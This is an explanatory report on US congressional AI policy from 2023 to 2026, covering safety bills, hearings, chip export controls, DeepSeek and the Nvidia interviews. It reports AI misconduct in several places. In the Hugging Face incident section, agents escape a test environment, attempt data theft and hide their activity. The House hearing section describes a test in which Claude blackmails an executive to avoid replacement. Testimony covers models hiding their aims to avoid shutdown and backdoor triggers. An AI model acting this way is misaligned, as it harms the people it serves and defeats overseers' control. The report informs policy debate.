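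The bill's supervised trials are a sensible idea, because some federal rules assume that a person is doing the work and a trial could show whether those rules still make sense. The appeal process is harder to defend, because it would let a political office overrule the agency that knows the risk. The bill also did not address state laws, which were Cruz's main complaint.

### Warner's 45-day bill

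By September 2026, AI companies had disclosed several cases of their models hacking outside systems, including government websites. On September 29, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a safety bill by unanimous consent, but Cruz objected, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

Warner's bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers of the most advanced models would have had to put safety plans in place and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have had to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

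Cruz said he shared the concerns about safety, but thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he preferred a role for "independent judges". He also said that any federal standard must deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws", and described AI as an economic and ideological race with China. He did not want Congress to legislate hastily or without both parties.

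His complaint about haste was reasonable, since Warner was asking the Senate to pass a bill that did not yet have a number. The argument about China is less clear. A 45-day wait does harm if Chinese companies are close behind, but how much depends on how much of that time a company would spend on its own testing anyway. Brian Schatz of Hawaii, who co-sponsored the bill, asked whether companies heading for enormous stock market listings would regulate themselves when their shareholders wanted profit.

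On the same day, Trump and AI executives signed voluntary commitments at the White House, and House Speaker Mike Johnson declined to promise legislation. Cruz said he was still working with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on a bill about catastrophic risks. Two weeks earlier, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, had described a draft by Senate negotiators that combined preemption with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. The draft would take power from the states, as the 2025 moratorium would have, but it would also give the federal government new power.

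### Cantwell's six principles

Cantwell had no part in Thune's negotiations. On October 7, 2026, she published her own framework. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) lists its six principles. The first three concern enforceable safety standards, continuous testing and auditing, and disclosure with consequences for failure. The others cover partnerships between government and industry, protections for children and workers, and international cooperation on standards.

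NIST would write standards for systems that could cause a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack, a biological or nuclear weapon, or a loss of human control. Models with dangerous capabilities, or the ability to improve themselves in ways that might bypass safety controls, would get closer review. Open-source models would have their own standards. Government and outside experts would test models continuously. Developers could release a model only after an independent audit confirmed that it met the standards.

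A Democratic committee aide told Roll Call that tests of whether a model can help design a nuclear or biological weapon may need national security experts, while an outside group might be better at testing whether agents deceive their operators (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Developers would have to disclose risks publicly and report safety incidents, including "unsafe recursive self-improvement", in which a model develops itself or other models without human instruction.

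This went well beyond Cantwell's earlier bills. As recently as early 2026, she had co-sponsored Todd Young's bill to put CAISI into law and have it develop voluntary testing standards. But the framework had no legislative text and left enforcement to later negotiations. The aide said penalties could be civil or criminal, depending on the violation. Giving NIST the power to stop the release of a model that failed its audit would turn it into something close to the licensing body that Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed in 2023.

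### Hawley's 2025 hearings on copyright and chatbots

Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on July 16, 2025, about the copyrighted works that companies use to train AI. Maxwell Pritt, a lawyer for authors suing the companies, said they had knowingly downloaded pirated books. The novelist David Baldacci said a chatbot had produced, within seconds, a plot that resembled his books. The month before the hearing, two federal judges had ruled that training on books could be fair use, an exception to copyright that allows some copying without permission. Edward Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, wanted Congress to leave that question to the courts.

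Hawley accused AI companies of "the largest intellectual property theft in American history", according to Townhall. On July 21, he and Richard Blumenthal introduced the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, which would let people sue any company that used their personal data or copyrighted works without clear consent. When asking for consent, a company would have to name every third party given access to the data. In a statement from Hawley's office, Blumenthal argued that people needed their own legal remedies and could not rely on government enforcement alone.

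The AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act would make the fair use argument largely irrelevant, since a developer would need permission whether or not copyright law required it. That would help authors, but getting consent for millions of works would be slow and expensive, and the largest companies could most easily afford it. The bill went to the Judiciary Committee, and wtfvote.us's page on the bill lists no action after that.

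On September 16, 2025, the subcommittee heard from Matthew Raine, whose 16-year-old son had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, and Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide after becoming attached to a chatbot on the companion service Character.AI. On October 28, Hawley introduced the GUARD Act at a news conference. Parents attended, according to his office in *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025). Blumenthal, Warner, Chris Murphy of Connecticut and Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, co-sponsored the bill.

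The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for anyone under 18. Companies that run chatbots would have to verify users' ages, and The Washington Times (2025) reported that companions would also have to disclose that they are not human and have no professional credentials. The bill would create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots solicit sexually explicit conversations with minors or encourage them to harm themselves or others, as Roll Call (2025) reported. The age check would affect the most people, because a company can't identify minors without checking adults too.

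A month before the GUARD Act, Hawley joined Dick Durbin of Illinois, the ranking member of the full Judiciary Committee, in a broader product liability bill, the AI LEAD Act. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* describes the bill as creating a federal ground for suing when an AI system causes harm. Hawley had asked for something like this in May 2023. Unlike Cruz's moratorium, the bill would override state law only where the two conflicted, so it would set a national minimum and leave most state protections in place.

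The only enacted measure on the law firm Steptoe's (2026) tracker of selected AI bills, as updated in February 2026, was Cruz's Take It Down Act. The GUARD Act, introduced four months earlier, had therefore not become law. It and the rest of Hawley's 2025 bills have until January 3, 2027 to pass.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

On September 29, 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal also introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would set up a programme in the Department of Energy to test powerful AI models. The department runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, so it already has experts who can handle secret work. The bill covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, a numerical threshold that the senators' 2023 framework lacked.

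Developers would have to submit these models for testing before deployment. The tests would look for risks of weaponisation and loss of control, according to MacKenzie in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, a statement from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports the bill. The programme would also track effects on civil liberties and workers, according to Senator Hawley's office in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025). On request, developers would have to hand over their code, training data and model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. A developer that deployed a model without complying would face a penalty of $1 million a day. The energy secretary would report to Congress each year with recommendations, which could include permanent regulation.

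The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) reported that Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". The worry is fair. Although the bill would require companies to take part and provide information rather than reach a particular score, the department would decide when they had complied, and that power would give it a veto. Collecting the weights of every leading model in one place would also give thieves a second place to steal them from.

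A year later, the two senators were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on AI legislation, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

### September 30, 2026: agents that hacked outside systems

Hawley held his next AI hearing in a Homeland Security subcommittee he also chaired. It focused mainly on a July 2026 incident at the model-hosting company Hugging Face. About 1,200 OpenAI agents had broken out of a test environment, tried to steal data and concealed their activity, according to the Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*.

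Before the hearing, Hawley sent Altman 16 questions about the attack and called OpenAI's conduct "reckless", the privacy association IAPP reported. He also invited Altman to testify. Altman declined, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). OpenAI said it received the invitation only on the Friday before the Wednesday hearing and had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in the preceding weeks. Jenner & Block notes that the chair of the full Homeland Security Committee can issue a subpoena without the ranking member's consent, but Hawley led only a subcommittee.

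The five witnesses who attended included Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, said that models were getting better at recognising tests and might hide their aims to avoid a shutdown. According to LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, he wanted "embedded evaluations", in which independent researchers get the same access as employees while a model is in development. He also asked for human-readable records of models' reasoning, but warned that within 12 months models might develop a language that humans could not understand, which would make such records much less useful.

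Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated a 50 percent chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028. He wanted companies to disclose their incident logs and how much computing power they use to keep models under control. He also suggested that the government make them shift computing power away from automating AI research. Kurt Gaudette of the security firm Dragos described an attack on a water utility in which a model guided the attacker into the control network and tried more than 2,800 logins.

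Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, explained why existing law might not reach the companies. Hacking laws often require proof of intent, and lawmakers wrote them with human hackers in mind. If an agent breaks into a computer without being told to, a prosecutor may have no one to charge. Ohm thought that state injury law and the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices could cover some cases. He also proposed strict liability, which makes a company pay without proof of carelessness, for deaths and serious injuries. Derek Johnson of CyberScoop similarly found in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) that existing law might offer no clear answer.

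Hawley compared an AI agent to any other product, saying that if a company builds one recklessly and it crashes a hospital's emergency room, "the people who made it" should be responsible. The AI Agent Accountability Act, which he prepared with Murphy, would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. Operators would face criminal and civil liability if they recklessly used an agent that caused hacking damage. Developers would face the same liability if they failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases.

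The words "should have known" partly solve Ohm's problem with intent. But by late 2026, any leading developer should know that its agents can hack, so most cases would depend on whether its precautions were reasonable. Courts could judge this more easily with agreed safety standards, which Cantwell's framework was meant to supply. Open models make the question even harder, because users can remove the precautions.

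Hawley's Republican colleagues did not criticize the liability plan in detail, but most had other priorities. Rick Scott of Florida said the Chinese Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life and that the US had to stay competitive. Joni Ernst of Iowa accepted that people had fears about AI but did not want to "fall behind China". Ashley Moody of Florida was closer to Hawley and asked about fraud, harm to children and incident reporting. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the ranking member, saw growing agreement that voluntary commitments were not enough.

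Hawley also rejected the companies' request for an antitrust exemption as part of a national AI law. He said they were asking for regulation but wanted to write it themselves. In an op-ed the day before, he had called for mandatory testing before deployment, which put him closer to Warner and Cantwell than to Cruz.

Reports differ on whether Hawley and Murphy formally introduced their bill. Nextgov's Edward Graham (2026) reported on October 1 that they had, in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. LaCasse wrote a day later that they had announced plans to introduce it. Either way, the bill had three months left before the Congress ended.

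### The November 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, taking at least 54 Senate seats and 250 House seats, according to K&L Gates' *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026). The Senate's new majority party chooses the chairs, usually based mainly on seniority, so Cantwell is in line to lead Commerce again in January 2027, with Cruz in the minority. Durbin is retiring, and Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island plans to succeed him as the senior Democrat on Judiciary, which would make Whitehouse its chair.

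Democrats still had to assign the subcommittee posts, including the privacy and technology panel that Blumenthal chaired until January 2025. Hawley will lose the power to call hearings on his own, but his bills may have better prospects because most of his co-sponsors are Democrats.

Some Democrats thought the existing committees were too slow. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan Senate select committee to coordinate AI policy, Keith reported in September (*Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, 2026). John Hickenlooper made a similar proposal on November 19 in a letter to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen about the race for majority leader. He asked for a plan on the new leader's first day that would support outside evaluation of models and hold companies accountable, and he wanted senators to consider banning recursive self-improvement (Senator Hickenlooper's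 office, 2026). The next day, the Associated Press reported that Senate Democrats were still debating how best to regulate AI quickly (*Senator proposes select committee on AI*, 2026).

Hickenlooper wanted the select committee to have "power and resources" and to complement the existing committees, but he did not say whether it could mark up bills. Without that authority, it could still investigate companies and hold hearings, but Commerce and Judiciary would handle most of the legislative work.

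## The House China committee on chips, DeepSeek and AGI, 2023–2026

The House created its select committee on China in January 2023. Its formal name and most of its publications refer to the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, was the first chair, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, was the first ranking member. John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, became chair when Gallagher left Congress in April 2024. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, replaced Krishnamoorthi in January 2026.

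The committee cannot mark up bills, so it issues reports, writes to companies and holds hearings, and its members introduce bills that go to other committees. One of these, Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi's bill to force the sale of TikTok, became law in April 2024, seven weeks after they introduced it. On AI, the committee has mostly pressed for tighter controls on chips.

### Why the US controls AI chips

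Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips working together. Nvidia designs most of them, and Chinese manufacturers cannot yet make equally good ones in the same numbers. Chips are easier to control than ideas or code because they are physical objects that pass through customs. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell the most advanced AI chips to China.

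Nvidia then designed a chip for China, the H800, that fell just under the limits, and the department restricted that too a year later. The Trump administration restricted another Nvidia chip, the H20, in April 2025, let sales resume that summer, and announced in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy the more powerful H200.

### The DeepSeek report

On April 16, 2025, eight days after the House Science hearing on DeepSeek, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi published a report called *DeepSeek Unmasked*. It accused the Chinese company of sending Americans' data to China, censoring answers, using restricted American chips and copying American models.

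The evidence on data storage was strong, because DeepSeek said in its own privacy policy that it kept users' information on servers in China. The report also traced part of the company's web infrastructure to China Mobile, a state-owned company that the US government has listed as a Chinese military company. Krishnamoorthi later said DeepSeek was sending data "straight into the hands of the CCP". His claim goes further than the privacy policy, although Chinese law can compel companies to help the intelligence services. Anyone could check the censorship by asking the chatbot about Taiwan or the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre.

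The report relied on an outside estimate that DeepSeek had about 60,000 Nvidia chips. DeepSeek had reported using 2,048 H800s to train V3, the model it built R1 on. Both figures could be right, because the estimate covers all of the company's chips, while DeepSeek's figure covers only those used in one training run. Some of the chips were legal to sell to China when DeepSeek got them. The committee asked Nvidia for details of its Asian customers. Nvidia said it followed the government's directions on what it could sell and where.

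The last accusation concerned distillation, which means training a model to imitate a stronger model's outputs. OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning. OpenAI had the usage records, but it was also a competitor and did not publish enough for outsiders to check the claim. DeepSeek's researchers wrote in *Nature* in September 2025 that their training data included web pages with text from OpenAI's models, but that they had not included it deliberately.

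### June 25, 2025: racing China and keeping control

Two months after the report, the committee questioned three witnesses about the AI competition with China. The official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025), records Moolenaar describing a new Cold War with AI at its centre. Krishnamoorthi agreed about the rivalry but also played a clip from *The Matrix*, in which the last humans fight an army of machines. He defined AGI as AI that meets or exceeds human capabilities and can act without human intervention. His definition adds independent action to the usual one, and a system that acts by itself is harder to control than one that only answers questions.

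Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, expected AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center" by late 2026 or early 2027. He thought the US could build it first, but said winning would not be enough if the technology was unsafe. He described a test in which Anthropic made its model Claude Opus 4 an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails. The emails implied that the company would soon replace the model and that the executive in charge of this was having an affair. In some runs, Claude tried to blackmail the executive. Clark said models from every major developer behaved similarly in tests, though the situation was extreme and nobody had yet seen such behaviour in the real world.

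Clark asked Congress to strengthen export controls, fund model testing at CAISI and speed up the government's use of AI. Stronger export controls would also help his company, Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and needs large numbers of the same chips. But his argument doesn't depend on Anthropic's interests. If computing power is what limits a developer, selling chips to China helps Chinese companies build systems that American regulators cannot inspect.

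Mark Beall of the advocacy group AI Policy Network, who had helped set up the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, said the US was in two races. One was with China for commercial and military advantage. The other was "humanity against time", to prepare for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, before someone built it and lost control.

To compete with China, Beall wanted to protect American technology better and have the military adopt AI faster. He cited an estimate that smugglers had taken 100,000 advanced chips, worth about $2 billion, into China in 2024. To deal with superintelligence, he wanted a classified programme to test models for weaponisation and loss of control. Hawley and Blumenthal proposed such a programme in a bill three months later. If uncontrollable systems seemed close, Beall also wanted narrow talks with China on limits that each side could verify.

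Thomas Mahnken, who led the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank, thought the US could lose by slowing itself down out of fear or by carelessly letting China take its inventions. He supported export controls but did not expect them to be enough, because China would improve its own technology. Controls on nuclear technology had worked fairly well, he said, because the materials and knowledge were well defined and few people had them, both of which are less true of AI.

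Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, thought safety and speed were conflicting values, and asked how far safety work might set the US back in the AI race. Clark disagreed that they conflicted. He said seat belts and airbags had helped to sell cars, and safer AI would attract customers in the same way. When Johnson asked whether too much emphasis on safety could slow the country down, Mahnken answered "Absolutely."

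Clark's comparison works best for faults that hurt the buyer. Customers will pay for a model that doesn't delete their files, but they have less reason to pay for one that refuses to help a stranger make a biological weapon. Beall had made a stronger argument earlier in the hearing. He said that each country's speed relative to the other was what mattered, so the US could also protect its lead by slowing China down. On that view, export controls give American companies time for safety work. The time is useful only if the companies use it that way, and the controls don't require them to.

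Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether the blackmail test should worry him. Clark said it should not, because American companies study this behaviour and publish what they find, whereas nobody would know if a Chinese model did the same. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could behave well for six months and then change. Clark said a developer could train a model to do that in response to a trigger phrase, and that an Anthropic team would need about a month to check one model for it. Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt much better.

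Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about AI that does its own research and development. Clark said that if a system occasionally tries blackmail, nobody would want it to design its successor. Beall called this the "very clear red line in which the danger starts", and said the government had to be involved in testing by then.

Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, compared the competition to the Manhattan Project and said that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century. His claim assumes that the winning country could control the system it built. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether China, Russia or the US itself might lose control of a system that every country would then have to deal with. She asked for written answers because she had run out of time.

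Khanna asked whether third-party checks should be mandatory for the riskiest uses of AI. Clark thought it was too early for that because developers and the government first had to agree on the tests, ideally within a year. Exactly a year later, testing was still voluntary when the House Science Committee approved its bill to put CAISI into law.

The hearing took place six days before the Senate voted down Cruz's moratorium on state AI laws. Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, asked whether differing state laws would hold the country back. Beall and Clark both wanted federal rules and worried that an accident without any in place would lead to an extreme reaction. Clark told Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, that states should keep the option to act if Congress did not.

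### Bills on chip tracking and Chinese models

Moolenaar and other members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The bill would require a way to verify the location of advanced AI chips after sale, and would require companies to tell the government when they detected that chips had gone somewhere they should not. That summer, Nvidia argued against building tracking or remote shutdown features into chips, saying hackers could exploit them. This objection is stronger for a shutdown switch, which the bill did not require, than for a location check.

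On the day of the hearing, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, which would bar federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian models. Clark said the idea sounded sensible but he wanted to read the details. In December 2025, Congress adopted a narrower version in the defence act, which kept DeepSeek out of Defense Department systems.

Krishnamoorthi also said he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to follow human laws and be "aligned with human values". To enforce the values requirement, a regulator would need a test for good values. Clark told Khanna later in the hearing that agreed tests did not yet exist for much narrower dangers.

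In December 2026, with about a month of the term left, Moolenaar was still asking Congress to pass legislation against chip smuggling.

### The 2026 hearings on Chinese AI and a possible agreement

On April 16, 2026, a year after the DeepSeek report, the committee held a hearing on how Chinese companies acquire American chips and distil American models. One witness, Chan, testified that export controls had slowed the growth of Chinese computing power but also spurred China to make its own chips.

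Both supporters and opponents of the controls can use this evidence, depending on how quickly Chinese manufacturers catch up. If they need many years, the US gains a long lead in return for losing a market it might have lost anyway. If they need only a few, the controls will have helped to create a competitor. In June 2025 Clark told Torres that China was still several years behind the leading manufacturers. Distillation also weakens the controls, because a Chinese developer can learn from an American model over the internet without owning the chips used to train it.

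A hearing in September 2026 covered a verifiable US–China agreement on catastrophic AI risk. Moulton had suggested something similar in June 2025, comparing it to the Geneva Conventions, and Mahnken had replied that the two countries were very far from such an agreement. The hard part is verification, because each government would need some way of knowing what the other was training. One approach would be to track large collections of chips, but smuggling makes that harder because nobody can monitor chips whose location is unknown.

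### The Nvidia interviews

In December 2026 the committee and House Foreign Affairs jointly questioned two Nvidia executives. Foreign Affairs, chaired by Florida Republican Brian Mast, can mark up export-control bills. Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had bought Nvidia's chips. American and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed smuggled some of them to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review* (2026). Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

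"DeepSeek Unmasked," a report the House China committee released in April 2025, said that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China and had likely used unlawful distillation techniques to copy US models. It also said that DeepSeek appeared to rely on Nvidia chips subject to US export controls. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, and its ranking Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, wrote to Nvidia seeking information about its chip sales in Asia.

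Jensen Huang testified under oath on December 1. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reported that the closed interview lasted more than 11 hours. The chairs released the transcript three days later. "I don't dispute that there is smuggling," he told the lawmakers (EconoTimes, *House Panels Release Huang Record, Urge Export-Control Law by Year-End*, 2026). In 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). That claim was hard to maintain by the time of the interview, because in March 2026 prosecutors had charged three people tied to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China, and one had pleaded guilty.

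Huang still defended Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed. He said the company's investigations and site visits had found nothing to support the allegations, and that as far as he knew, Megaspeed had not diverted chips. But he did not know how many chips Megaspeed and its affiliates had bought, and was unsure how much revenue they had brought in.

In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), the chairs counted 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know", and accused Huang of "willful blindness". The count is weak evidence because it depends on what the lawmakers asked over 11 hours. His answers about Megaspeed's purchases are more troubling, because he did not know how many chips the company had bought and so could not personally know whether they were all accounted for.

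The Republican accounts of the interview also differ on whether Alice Huang had unmonitored access to Jensen Huang's devices in China. The takeaways published on the day of the interview say she did at least once. The chairs' later index to the transcript says only that she "could have had access".

In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, Huang (2026) said he had never given her sensitive or confidential information. He believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. The company had appointed a chief compliance officer, set up a board committee on export controls, and developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. He also said no company could stop smuggling alone.

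Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, gave his own sworn interview on December 2. He said that Nvidia's checks on Megaspeed as a prospective customer "did not find any red flags". A committee aide had just pointed out that Megaspeed had no reported revenue at the time and had passed to an apparent shell company days earlier. Teter compared chips to laptops and Toyota trucks, which their makers also cannot trace after sale. But the government does not restrict Toyota's sales for fear of strengthening a rival's military, and Nvidia's own anti-smuggling software suggests that a chip maker can do more than the comparison implies.

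Teter later put Megaspeed on a list of companies Nvidia would not sell to, after Megaspeed refused to let Nvidia inspect its sites in Malaysia. He said he told Huang "right away", but Huang told the Senate committee that he had not known immediately. One of them may have misremembered.

Nvidia did not tell the US government about the decision. The Chip Security Act might not have changed that, because it would require a company to report diversion it had detected, and Teter said he still did not know of any. A refused inspection is a warning sign of diversion rather than proof, so Congress would have to broaden the reporting duty to cover it.

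Huang had testified that Teter was responsible for export compliance. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar: NVIDIA’s Top Lawyer Deepens National Security Concerns* (2026), Moolenaar complained that Teter in turn passed responsibility to his subordinates. Gregory Meeks of New York, the ranking member of Foreign Affairs, also got the impression that nobody at Nvidia was in charge of export controls. Teter said one "must consider the possibility" that Huang had wanted him to talk to the government about Megaspeed as a favour to Alice Huang, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026).

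Moolenaar used both interviews to push for new legislation. In a statement on the evening of Huang's interview (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar*, 2026), he asked Congress to add bipartisan export-control provisions to the National Defense Authorization Act before the end of December. Congress passes this defence bill every year, so members often attach measures that might not get a vote on their own. Moolenaar also had little time left as chair, since Democrats were due to take over the House in January.

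He said Huang had begun to soften his opposition to anti-smuggling legislation. *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026) describes Huang as accepting strong licensing rules for advanced chips. But Huang argued against tighter export controls in his opening statement to the two House committees (Stanciuc, *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*, 2026). According to the chairs' index, he also told the lawmakers that selling Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China would be good for America. Nvidia may therefore accept stricter enforcement against smugglers while continuing to oppose limits on what it can legally sell to China.
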